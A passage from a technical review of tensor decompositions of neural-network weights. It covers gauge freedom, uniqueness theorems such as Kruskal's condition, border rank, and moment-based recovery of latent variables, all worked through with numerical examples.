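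The distribution can change even when the network's predictions do not. In a bilinear layer, multiplying a hidden unit's detector vector by ten and dividing its output vector by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged. But in a probability table made from the detector vectors, that unit now has ten times its former weight relative to the others, so any class in which it was prominent becomes more probable.

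The theorems would give latent variables of language if they were applied to a table of the probabilities of every sequence of tokens. A trained language model defines such a table implicitly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries for three-token sequences alone, and each entry depends on every layer of the network through many nonlinear steps. The weights of a single layer are not a factor of that table in any of the formats discussed here.

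## Theorems on whether the factors are unique

The other standard that Tarasov and colleagues apply is uniqueness. Suppose a researcher decomposes a stack of attention weights and finds that column 1 of the head factor is large for head 3 and close to zero for every other head. A colleague runs a different program on the same weights and gets factors that multiply out to exactly the same tensor, but each column of her head factor mixes several heads. Both results fit the weights equally well, so neither researcher has grounds to say what column 1 represents. This affects all three readings of a factor, because the two versions of column 1 would give a discrete variable different probabilities, would give a continuous variable different directions, and would damage the network in different ways if deleted.

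### Gauge freedom

Take a Tucker decomposition whose head mode has two columns. Let $A$ be the factor matrix, with one row per head, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the slices of the core that go with the two columns. Now rotate the columns by an angle $\theta$ and rotate the core slices to compensate:

$$A' = A\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{aligned} G'_1 &= \cos\theta\, G_1 + \sin\theta\, G_2 \\ G'_2 &= -\sin\theta\, G_1 + \cos\theta\, G_2 \end{aligned}$$

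The two rotations cancel, so the tensor is the same for every $\theta$. If there are only two heads, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), then column 1 stands for head 1 and column 2 for head 2. Rotating by 45 degrees changes the rows to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Column 1 is now proportional to the average of the two heads, and column 2 to the difference between them. Any invertible matrix can replace the rotation, and each mode can have its own matrix. Physicists call the freedom to choose these matrices gauge freedom.

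A tensor train has the same freedom at every bond. If $S_n$ is the invertible matrix used at bond $n$, the cores change as follows:

$$G^{(n)}_{i} \;\rightarrow\; S_{n-1}\, G^{(n)}_{i}\, S_n^{-1}$$

With a bond dimension of 2, $S_n$ could be the rotation above, which would mix the two values of the bond index as it mixed the two heads. The 100 × 100 × 100 tensor train with bond dimension 10 stores 12,000 numbers, but 200 of them are redundant because each of its two bonds allows a 10 × 10 matrix $S_n$.

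Hamreras and colleagues note that the intermediate values at the bond in two gauge-related versions of a tensor-train layer differ by a matrix multiplication. A linear classifier can therefore read the same information from the whole bond vector in both versions, but a score for one coordinate, such as how strongly it responds to one class of images, generally differs between them.

Standard algorithms remove most of the freedom by convention. Requiring the columns of a factor matrix to be orthonormal rules out all invertible matrices except rotations and reflections. The higher-order singular value decomposition, the usual algorithm for Tucker, also requires the slices of the core to be orthogonal and sorts them by size. If no two slices have the same size, only the signs of the columns remain free. If two slices are equally large, their two columns can still be rotated freely, and if they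 are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the columns by a large angle. Tensor trains have a similar canonical form, which sorts each bond by singular value.

The canonical form makes results reproducible but doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful. Suppose a weight matrix has two equally strong parts, which write to the output along the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and read from two orthogonal input directions. The singular value decomposition always returns orthogonal output directions, so it can't return these two. It returns their sum and difference, rescaled to length one, with singular values 1.26 and 0.63. If a researcher names the returned directions after two concepts, each name will refer to a combination of both parts.

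Some properties of the factors don't depend on the choice of gauge. The columns always span the same space. If the columns are required to be orthonormal, the lengths of the rows and the angles between them are also fixed, so a researcher can report that heads 3 and 7 have similar rows.

### How a third mode fixes the factors

A matrix written as a sum of two or more outer products has the same gauge freedom. CP does not have this freedom when the tensor has at least three modes, because the same vectors have to fit several matrices at once.

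Consider a tensor with two components and two slices along its third mode:

$$S_1 = c_{11}\, a_1 b_1^{\top} + c_{12}\, a_2 b_2^{\top}, \qquad S_2 = c_{21}\, a_1 b_1^{\top} + c_{22}\, a_2 b_2^{\top}$$

If $S_1$ is invertible, the matrix $S_2 S_1^{-1}$ has $a_1$ and $a_2$ as its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $c_{21}/c_{11}$ and $c_{22}/c_{12}$. For example, let $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (1, 1)$, let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the coordinate axes, and give the components weights 1 and 1 in the first slice and 2 and 3 in the second. Then

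$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2&3\\0&3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_2 S_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\0&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of the last matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the calculation recovers both directions even though they aren't orthogonal. If the weights in the second slice were 2 and 2, $S_2 S_1^{-1}$ would be twice the identity matrix. Every vector would then be an eigenvector, so the gauge freedom would return. Components are therefore identifiable only if their strengths vary differently along the third mode.

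Kruskal's condition extends this to more components. It uses the k-rank of a factor matrix, which is the largest number $k$ such that every choice of $k$ columns is linearly independent. A matrix with two parallel columns has k-rank 1, however many other columns it has. A CP decomposition with $R$ components and factor matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ is unique, apart from the order of the components and the scale of their vectors, if

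$$k_A + k_B + k_C \;\geq\; 2R + 2$$

In the example all three k-ranks are 2, so their sum is 6, the minimum the condition requires for two components. When the weights tie, $k_C$ falls to 1 and the condition fails. The freedom of scale includes signs, since flipping the signs of two vectors in a component leaves their product unchanged. We therefore can't interpret the sign of a factor vector's entry for a head without looking at the other vectors in the component.

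Suppose a 4 × 4 × 4 tensor has generic factors, whose entries are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Any four random vectors in four dimensions are linearly independent, and five never are, so with four or more components each factor has k-rank 4 and the three k-ranks sum to 12. Uniqueness is guaranteed for five components, which require a sum of at least 2 × 5 + 2 = 12, but not for six, which require 14.

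Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, and it can be far too strict for tensors with one long mode. For a generic 8 × 8 × 50 tensor, it guarantees uniqueness up to 14 components. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) generalises a well-known result that guarantees uniqueness up to 49. But trained weights aren't random draws, and two heads may have learned nearly the same thing, for example, so a generic guarantee doesn't show that a particular network's factors are unique.

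### What is unique in a block-term decomposition

*Decompositions of a Higher-Order Tensor in Block Terms* (De Lathauwer, 2008) introduced block-term decompositions and derived conditions under which the blocks are unique. The factors inside each block are still not unique, because each block is a small Tucker decomposition with its own gauge freedom. When the blocks are unique, each block's subspace in every mode is fixed, but any basis of that subspace can be used.

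The easiest type to follow is a block with a single vector in one mode and several directions in the other two:

$$X = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \circ E_r, \qquad E_r = B_r C_r^{\top}$$

Here $\circ$ is the outer product, $E_r$ is a matrix of rank $L_r$, and $B_r$ and $C_r$ have $L_r$ columns each. For any invertible $S$, replacing $B_r$ with $B_r S$ and $C_r$ with $C_r S^{-\top}$ (the transposed inverse) leaves $E_r$ unchanged. Domanov and De Lathauwer therefore define uniqueness by the terms $a_r \circ E_r$ rather than by $B_r$ and $C_r$.

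They restate two of De Lathauwer's results for this type. In one, the blocks are unique if no two of the vectors $a_r$ are parallel and the columns of all the $B_r$ together are linearly independent, as are those of all the $C_r$. The proof takes two mixtures of slices and computes eigenvalues, as in the example above. A block of rank $L_r$ gives an eigenvalue that occurs $L_r$ times. The eigenvectors of a repeated eigenvalue determine a subspace but no particular basis for it, so the computation recovers the subspace and its dimension, but not individual directions within it.

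The other result is a version of Kruskal's condition for blocks of equal rank. It counts how many whole blocks of columns, rather than single columns, are always independent. When the condition holds, the vectors $a_r$ are unique. If they are linearly independent, the matrices $E_r$ are also unique. A tensor can thus determine one factor matrix of a decomposition without determining the rest.

These early conditions often guaranteed uniqueness for far fewer terms than the actual limit. For an 8 × 8 × 50 tensor with one block of rank 2 and otherwise single components, Domanov and De Lathauwer raise the number of terms for which uniqueness is guaranteed from 8 to 48.

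If a block stood for a concept that needs several directions, a unique subspace might be enough, because the concept would correspond to the subspace. The block would also have to be what *Tensor and Coupled Decompositions in Block Terms* calls irreducible, meaning that it can't be factorised further into terms of smaller rank. Otherwise, whether there is one concept or several depends on the block sizes the researcher chose.

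### When the best approximation doesn't exist

Kruskal's condition applies to exact decompositions, but a CP decomposition of trained weights is almost always approximate. In LLaMA-3-8B, the query and output weights stack into a five-mode tensor of size 32 × 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 128, with about 1.07 billion entries. For a five-mode tensor with $R$ components, the condition requires the k-ranks to add up to at least $2R + 4$, which generic factors satisfy up to 190 components. Merging some of the modes first raises this limit to about 4,100. But each component has fewer than 4,300 free parameters, so an exact decomposition needs at least 250,000 components unless the weights have very special structure.

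With a few hundred components, the factors describe a tensor that approximates the weights, not the weights themselves. Kruskal's condition can show that this tensor's factors are unique, but not that another run of the algorithm would find the same tensor, or even that a best approximation exists.

The polynomial $x^2y$ is the simplest case in which there isn't. It corresponds to a symmetric 2 × 2 × 2 tensor, and a cube such as $(x + ey)^3$ corresponds to a single component with the vector $(1, e)$ in all three modes. The tensor of $x^2y$ has rank 3, and one way to write it with three cubes is

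$$x^2y = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[(x+y)^3 - (x-y)^3 - 2y^3\right]$$

Two cubes are not enough for an exact match, but they can come as close as one likes:

$$\frac{(x+ey)^3 - x^3}{3e} = x^2y + e\,xy^2 + \frac{e^2}{3}\,y^3$$

As $e$ shrinks, the two unwanted terms on the right vanish. The weights of the two cubes, $1/(3e)$ and $-1/(3e)$, meanwhile grow without limit.

| $e$ | Size of each weight | Error relative to the tensor |
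|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 33 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 333 | 0.1% |

There is no best approximation with two components, because a smaller $e$ always gives a better one. A tensor's border rank is the smallest number of components that can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Here the border rank is 2, although the rank is 3. The gap can be much larger, and Arefin and colleagues point out that $x^{k-1}y$ has border rank 2 but needs $k$ tied units, each of which raises one projection to the power $k$. For example, $x^9y$ needs ten such units for an exact match, but two can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

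The two components in the bottom row of the table have no sensible interpretation. Their vectors, (1, 0.001) and (1, 0), are almost identical, so both components look like $x$, and the $y$ in $x^2y$ comes entirely from the tiny difference between them. Deleting either component leaves an error hundreds of times larger than the original tensor, so an ablation would make each look extremely important, but the size of the weights mostly reflects when the algorithm stopped.

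A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution has rank 3 with probability $1 - \pi/4$, or about 21 per cent, and de Silva and Lim (2008) proved that no real tensor of this size and rank has a best approximation with two components. Lim and Comon report that such failures occur over a wide range of dimensions, orders and ranks, and for any continuous measure of error. They trace the earliest published example to Bini, Capovani, Lotti and Romani's fast algorithm for approximate matrix multiplication, which deliberately uses five diverging components to approach a tensor of rank 6.

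A penalty on the size of the factors stops the divergence, but the result then depends on the strength of the penalty. Non-negativity stops it without a penalty because it keeps the weights bounded. Lim and Comon warn that the absence of cancellation is not a sufficient explanation for this. Two opposite multiples of the same component can also grow and cancel, but merging them into one component removes the divergence. The cubes of $x + ey$ and $x$ can't be merged in this way. Non-negativity makes the fit worse. The tensor of $x^2y$ has no negative entries, but two non-negative components can't come closer to it than some fixed distance.

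### Non-negative factors that are not unique

Non-negative factors are not always unique. The table with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 had two explanations, and there are infinitely many others. If its rows are two documents and its columns are two words, document 1 uses the words in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4, and document 2 uses them in the proportions 0.4 and 0.6. Each row of the next table gives a pair of topics that reproduces both documents exactly.

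| Topic A | Topic B | Share of topic A in document 1 | Share of topic A in document 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |

Donoho and Stodden (2003) explained this geometrically in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* If there are three topics, they are the corners of a triangle. The triangle must contain all the documents, since each document is a mixture of topics, and it must stay within the region where every word has a non-negative probability. If there is room between the documents and the edge of that region, many triangles fit. The factors are unique only if enough of the data lies on the edge.

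Later work on topic models uses a condition that is easier to picture, which is that every topic has an anchor word that occurs in no other topic. For football, this might be "goalkeeper". An anchor word has the same distribution over the documents as its topic, while every other word's distribution is a mixture of the topics' distributions. One can therefore find the topics by looking for the words with the most extreme distributions, provided that no topic's distribution is a mixture of the others'.

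The table of counts may not be enough to test the assumption that language has anchor words. In the example above, only the topics in the first row have anchor words. But we could equally well assume that every topic has a document devoted entirely to it, which selects the topics in the last row, and both assumptions fit the data perfectly.

A third observed variable often makes the factors unique, because Kruskal's condition applies to non-negative components as well as signed ones. A naive Bayes model with three observed variables and generic probabilities can therefore have unique classes if there are few enough of them.

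Tensor trains don't benefit in the same way. Suppose every entry of every core is strictly positive and the bond dimension is at least 2. Inserting a matrix $S$ very close to the identity and its inverse at a bond changes the entries only slightly, so all the cores stay positive. After normalisation, the result is another valid hidden Markov model of the same sequences, with different states. This applies to the version that emits symbols on transitions and may have different cores at each position. Such a tensor train meets both conditions that Tarasov and colleagues set for a probabilistic reading, but its hidden states are still partly arbitrary. Zeros in the cores can reduce this freedom, because even a small change may make an entry negative.

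### Freedom in the attention weights

So far the tensor has stayed fixed while its factors changed. But the query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ of an attention head can themselves change without affecting its scores, which equal $x^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} x'$ for the tokens $x$ and $x'$. For any invertible matrix $S$,

$$(W_Q S)(W_K S^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

With a head dimension of 128, $S$ has 16,384 free entries. The value and output matrices have a similar freedom because a head uses only their product.

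If all heads shared the same $S$, this would do little harm to a CP decomposition of the stacked query weights. The vectors for the head dimension would change along with $S$, and the vectors for the other modes would stay as they were. But heads with their own keys can each have a different $S$. Take two heads with a head dimension of 2, reading from a model of width 2, and let the query matrix of both be the identity. The stack is a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank 2. Its two slices are equal, so its components aren't unique. Now change only head 2, and adjust its keys to compensate:

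- If $S$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, the stack still has rank 2, but its two components are now unique.
- If $S$ is a rotation by 90 degrees, the stack has rank 3, because $S_2 S_1^{-1}$ is a rotation and has no real eigenvectors. It has no best approximation with two components.

All three versions of the network give identical outputs. But the number of components in the stack, whether they are unique, and whether a best approximation exists all depend on which version training happened to produce.

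Rotary position embeddings, which LLaMA-3-8B and many other models use, remove much of this freedom. They divide the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes $x^{\top} W_Q R_{\Delta} W_K^{\top} x'$, where the rotation $R_{\Delta}$ depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens. For the scores to stay the same at every distance, $S$ must commute with all of these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. That leaves two free parameters per pair, or 128 per head instead of 16,384.

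The head dimension now has some meaning, since each pair of coordinates has its own rotation rate, which is the same in every head. But the 90-degree rotation in the example is still allowed. Sharing keys restricts the freedom further, because in LLaMA-3-8B four query heads use the same key head and must share the same $S$. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom because there is no rotary embedding between them, so a stack that includes output weights is still largely arbitrary along its head dimension.

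Stacking the products $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ instead avoids the problem, at least in a model without rotary embeddings. This tensor has one slice per head, and each head is a block of the type $a_r \circ E_r$. Suppose each head has its own keys, the columns of all the query matrices together are linearly independent, and so are those of all the key matrices. Then the blocks are unique by De Lathauwer's result, and one could recover the heads even if the slices had been mixed together. The 128 query directions within a head are not unique, so the theorem identifies only the heads, which the designers put there themselves.

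### Freedom in bilinear layers

Because only the symmetric part of a bilinear layer's tensor counts, one can add any antisymmetric matrix $K$, for which $K^{\top} = -K$, to an output's slice of the tensor without changing that output. For example, these two matrices both compute $x_1 x_2$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0&5\\-4&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

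The left matrix has one component and the right has two. Averaging each matrix with its transpose turns both into the matrix with 0.5 in its two off-diagonal entries. This removes the ambiguity, so it makes sense to decompose only the symmetric part.

Even the symmetric part doesn't always determine the hidden units. Suppose that two units compute $x_1 x_2$ and $x_3 x_4$ and both add their result to the same output. Then

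$$x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 = (x_1 + x_3)\,x_2 + x_3\,(x_4 - x_2)$$

and the right-hand side describes two different units with the same total. A researcher who reads the units on the left as two separate interactions, one between inputs 1 and 2 and the other between inputs 3 and 4, has no better claim than one who reads the units on the right.

If the two units write to different outputs, the ambiguity disappears. After symmetrisation, a hidden unit with input vectors $u$ and $v$ and output vector $w$ is a block $w \circ \tfrac{1}{2}(uv^{\top} + vu^{\top})$, whose matrix has rank 2 unless $u$ and $v$ are parallel. By De Lathauwer's result, the blocks are unique if no two units have parallel output vectors and all the input vectors of all the units are linearly independent. Within a block, $u$ and $v$ are also unique apart from scale and order, because a product of two linear expressions factorises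 in only one way. Arefin and colleagues call one of these vectors the detector and the other the value vector, but swapping them in any unit of a purely bilinear layer leaves the output unchanged, so the labels are meaningful only if a nonlinear function acts on one of the two.

A layer with 4,096 inputs can meet the independence condition only if it has at most 2,048 hidden units, because each unit uses two input vectors. According to Tarasov and colleagues, the feed-forward layers of current language models typically have two to four times as many hidden units as inputs. This theorem does not guarantee that the factors of a bilinear layer of that width are unique.

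## Theorems on real-valued factors that recover latent variables

Tarasov and colleagues give factors a probabilistic reading only if they are non-negative and normalised. The strongest argument against this rule comes from theorems in statistics showing that tensor decompositions recover hidden topics, clusters and signals without restricting the signs of the factors. The tensor in these theorems is usually a moment tensor, whose entries are averages of products of data coordinates. For a data vector $x$, entry $(i,j,k)$ of the third moment is the average of $x_i x_j x_k$ over the data.

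### Recovering topics from triples of words

Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, start with a naive Bayes model of documents. Each document has a single hidden topic, which is topic $i$ with probability $w_i$, and every word follows that topic's distribution $\mu_i$. If we write each word as a vector with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere, averages of products become joint probabilities. The moments of two and three words from the same document then have the entries

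$$(M_2)_{ab} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mu_i(a)\, \mu_i(b), \qquad (M_3)_{abc} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mu_i(a)\, \mu_i(b)\, \mu_i(c)$$

where $\mu_i(a)$ is the probability of word $a$ in topic $i$. The formula for $M_3$ is a CP decomposition with one component per topic.

The probabilities of word pairs don't determine the topics. For example, the earlier table, with probability 0.3 for each match and 0.2 for each mismatch, can serve as $M_2$ for a vocabulary of two words. Each row below describes two topics that reproduce it exactly.

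| Topic A and its probability | Topic B and its probability | Probability that three words are all word 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), 5/6 | (0, 1), 1/6 | 0.18 |
| (0.75, 0.25), 4/9 | (0.3, 0.7), 5/9 | 0.2025 |
| (1, 0), 1/6 | (0.4, 0.6), 5/6 | 0.22 |

Only triples of words distinguish the three explanations. Suppose the top row is correct, so that $M_3$ contains the value 0.18. The algorithm recovers the topics in four steps.

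**Whitening** computes a matrix $W$ for which $W^{\top} M_2 W$ is the identity. Here the columns of $W$ are (1, 1) and (2.24, −2.24). The rescaled topic vectors $v_i = \sqrt{w_i}\, W^{\top}\mu_i$ are (0.91, 0.41) and (0.41, −0.91). They are perpendicular and have length one, although the original topic vectors $\mu_i$ are not perpendicular. The second rescaled vector has a negative entry, although no probability in the model is negative.

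**The orthogonal tensor.** Multiplying every mode of $M_3$ by $W$ gives

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sqrt{w_i}}\, v_i \otimes v_i \otimes v_i$$

where $\otimes$ is the outer product. This tensor has size $k \times k \times k$, however large the vocabulary is.

**Power iteration.** The algorithm starts from a random unit vector $u$ and repeatedly replaces it with the vector whose entry $i$ is $\sum_{j,l} T_{ijl}\, u_j u_l$, rescaled to length one. If $u$ contains an amount $c_i$ of $v_i$, one step changes this amount to $c_i^2/\sqrt{w_i}$ before rescaling. Because the amounts are squared, one quickly becomes much larger than the others. With the starting vector (0, 1), the smaller amount is initially 0.45 times the larger in absolute value, and this ratio falls to 0.089, 0.0036 and 0.000006 after one, two and three steps. The algorithm has then found the component (0.41, −0.91), which it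 subtracts from $T$ before starting again to find the other.

**Undoing the whitening.** The component just found has weight 2.45, which equals $1/\sqrt{w}$, so its topic has probability $w = 1/6$. Multiplying the vector by 2.45 and reversing the whitening gives (0, 1), which is topic B. The other component gives (0.6, 0.4) with probability 5/6.

The recovered topics are non-negative because the topics that generated the moments are, not because this procedure constrains them to be. If the moments are estimated from a finite sample, a few entries might be slightly negative, but they would still be estimates of probabilities.

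The components of an orthogonal tensor can be recovered even when two have equal weight. A matrix with equal eigenvalues does not determine the corresponding eigenvectors, because they can be rotated among themselves. In an orthogonal tensor, each $v_i$ attracts nearby starting vectors under power iteration, whatever its weight, but mixtures of the $v_i$ do not.

The theorem assumes that every document has one topic and at least three words, that the words are independent given the topic, and that every topic has positive probability. The topic vectors must also be linearly independent, so no topic's word distribution can be a linear combination of the others', and there can be no more topics than words in the vocabulary. *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) extends the approach to models with more hidden components than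 observed dimensions.

Anandkumar and colleagues prove an error bound for the case where the moments are estimated. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in $T$ along any single direction. If $\varepsilon$ is less than a constant times the smallest component weight divided by the number of components, then with high probability the algorithm finds every component. Each vector is off by at most $8\varepsilon$ divided by its weight, and each weight by at most $5\varepsilon$. The number of random restarts the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the number of components. Whitening can magnify the sampling error. In the example, $W$ lengthens some vectors by a factor of 3.2, so an error in $M_3$ can be about 32 times larger in $T$.

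A researcher can also detect when the model is wrong. A symmetric 10 × 10 × 10 tensor has 220 independent entries, while an orthogonal decomposition with ten components has only 55 free parameters. If the data come from a quite different process, the whitened tensor will usually be far from any tensor with an orthogonal decomposition, and the researcher can measure the distance.

### Discrete variables with signed factors

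Unlike in the topic model, the true factors in a mixture of Gaussian clusters are not probabilities. The mixture picks cluster $i$ with probability $w_i$ and adds spherical noise to the cluster's mean $\mu_i$, which can have entries of either sign. The raw third moment includes terms caused by the noise, but these depend only on the data's mean and the noise variance, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Subtracting them gives $M_3$ the same form as in the topic model.

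Here the hidden variable is discrete. The weights $w_i$ are the probabilities of the clusters, so they are still positive and still sum to one. But each factor vector is the average observation in a cluster, so its entries can be negative and don't need to sum to one. Tarasov and colleagues' condition is therefore too strict even for discrete latent variables, unless the tensor is a table of probabilities.

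Whether CP components match the latent variables can depend on which tensor is computed from the data. In latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model in which each document mixes several topics, the CP components of the raw third moment are not the topics. One must first subtract combinations of lower moments to recover the topics, and Anandkumar and colleagues note that this requires knowing a parameter that controls how strongly documents concentrate on a few topics.

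### Continuous variables and the rotation problem

Factor analysis is the classical model with continuous latent variables. It assumes that

$$x = Ah + z$$

where $x$ is what we observe, $h$ contains independent Gaussian hidden variables with mean zero and variance one, and $z$ is Gaussian noise that is independent from one observed variable to the next. The entries of $A$ are called loadings and can be negative. Probabilistic principal component analysis is the special case in which the noise has the same variance in every observed variable.

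Suppose two school tests depend only on a hidden verbal ability and two others only on a hidden mathematical ability, so the rows of $A$ are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Rotating the columns by 45 degrees turns each (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71) and each (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71). The first ability is now a general one that helps on all four tests, and the second is a leaning towards mathematics that helps on the mathematical tests and hurts on the verbal ones. If we rotate $h$ to match, $Ah$ doesn't change and the entries of $h$ are still independent Gaussians with variance one, so both versions give the same distribution of test scores.

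A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so neither more data nor a higher-order tensor can show which version is right. The individual directions of the latent variables are therefore arbitrary, even though the variables have a valid probability model.

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotation by assuming that the hidden variables, called sources, are independent and not Gaussian. Its tensor is the fourth cumulant, which is the fourth moment minus the part that the covariance already explains. For sources with mean zero and variance one, Anandkumar and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

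$$(M_4)_{abcd} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \kappa_i\, A_{ai}\, A_{bi}\, A_{ci}\, A_{di}, \qquad \kappa_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^4] - 3$$

Each source contributes one component, built from its column of $A$. The weight $\kappa_i$ is zero for a Gaussian source, so that source does not appear in the tensor.

For example, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the observed variables be $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. The data then consist of the four points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Multiplying each source by 1.41 without mixing them gives the four points (±1.41, ±1.41) instead. Both data sets have mean zero, variance 2 in each coordinate and no correlation, so factor analysis can't distinguish them. But their fourth cumulants differ, and the entry for the first coordinate is −4 in the mixed data and −8 in the unmixed data.

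The components in the mixed case are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with weight −2. Flipping the sign of a source flips its vector, but the entries of the second vector have opposite signs either way, so a method that allowed only non-negative factors could not find the correct answer.

### A latent-variable model of word embeddings

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, give word vectors a probabilistic interpretation. In their model, a hidden vector $c$ represents what the text is currently about and changes slowly from word to word. The model draws word $w$ with probability proportional to $\exp(v_w \cdot c)$, where $v_w$ is that word's embedding. Because exponentials are always positive, the entries of $v_w$ and $c$ can have either sign.

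The model leads to a formula that one can check against word counts. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For words that occur close together, and $d$-dimensional embeddings,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, w') \approx \frac{v_w \cdot v_{w'}}{d}$$

One can therefore estimate embeddings by factorising a matrix of PMI values. The derivation assumes that $c$ moves slowly and visits all directions equally, and that the word vectors are spread evenly over directions. The even spread of word vectors keeps the sum of the exponentials almost constant as $c$ moves, so the normalisation hardly affects the result.

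The latent variable in this model is the vector $c$, but its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating $c$ and all the word vectors together changes no dot product and hence no probability. Factor analysis has the same rotation problem. The model supports reading directions in the embedding space as features of the text, but it does not determine which ones. ICA would not find preferred directions either if the word vectors were spread evenly, though the embeddings of real models need not be.

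The model also treats the embedding table as a matrix with one row per word. It doesn't cover tensor-train factors that come from folding each row into an 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 block.

### Hidden Markov models with signed operators

A hidden Markov model is a tensor train, so its cores have gauge freedom at every bond. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, use this freedom to learn the model without ever guessing its hidden states. They write the probability of a sequence as

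$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \mathbf{1}^{\top} A_{x_t} \cdots A_{x_1} \pi$$

where $\pi$ holds the probabilities of the initial states and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The operator $A_x$ has one row and one column per state, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that state $j$ produces symbol $x$ and the chain then moves to state $i$.

The algorithm never sees these operators. It estimates the probabilities of single symbols, pairs and triples, applies a singular value decomposition to the table of pairs, and computes new operators

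$$B_x = S A_x S^{-1}$$

for a matrix $S$ that depends on the hidden model and is therefore unknown. This is a change of gauge, and the vectors at the two ends of the chain change to match. With exact probabilities of triples, the new operators give exact probabilities for sequences of any length. This requires that every initial state has positive probability and that the state-to-symbol and state-to-state probability tables have as many independent columns as there are states.

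As an example, take two states that are equally likely at the start, and let the chain stay in its current state with probability 0.8. State 1 produces symbol 1 with probability 0.9, and state 2 produces symbol 2 with probability 0.9. The true and the computed operators for symbol 2 are

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.18 \\ 0.02 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.192 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

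In this example, the probability of a sequence is the top-left entry of the product of its $B$ matrices. For symbol 2 twice in a row, this probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × (−0.192) = 0.346, and the true operators give the same number. A researcher who looked only at $B_2$ would see two negative entries and no transition probabilities, although the matrix belongs to an ordinary hidden Markov model.

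After the model has produced symbol 2 once, the internal vector is proportional to (1, −0.384). The true probabilities of the two states are then 0.26 and 0.74. The second coordinate is 0.8 times their difference (0.26 − 0.74), so its sign shows which state is more likely. Hsu and colleagues stress that these internal vectors are only linear transformations of distributions over hidden states, not the distributions themselves.

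A further eigenvalue decomposition recovers the states. The operator for symbol 1 in these coordinates has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.192, 0.3), so $B_1 + B_2$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.6. Then

$$B_2\,(B_1 + B_2)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.833 \\ -0.192 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, which are the probabilities of symbol 2 in the two states. The eigenvectors are the same for every symbol, so they fix the unknown change of basis, up to scale, and the transition probabilities follow. This is the same calculation that made CP components unique when a tensor had a third mode. Hsu and colleagues describe it in an appendix, crediting Mossel and Roch, but they don't recommend it because it is generally unstable when the probabilities come from a finite sample. The eigenvalues can lie so close together that small errors mix the eigenvectors.

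Hsu and colleagues' main algorithm also can't guarantee that its probability estimates lie between 0 and 1. Even exact operators of size $m$ don't imply $m$ hidden states. They report a later result by Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon that operators of this size can also represent models with more states, provided the transition matrix has rank $m$.

The hidden states can also be recovered from moments. Three consecutive symbols are independent given the middle state, so their joint probabilities form a tensor with a CP decomposition that has one component per state. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012) developed an efficient estimator for such models in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*. The transition probabilities must be the same at every step, whereas the cores of a general tensor train can differ.

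### Recovering the hidden units of a network

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, apply moment tensors to neural networks. They consider a network with one hidden layer, whose average output for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \sigma(a_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

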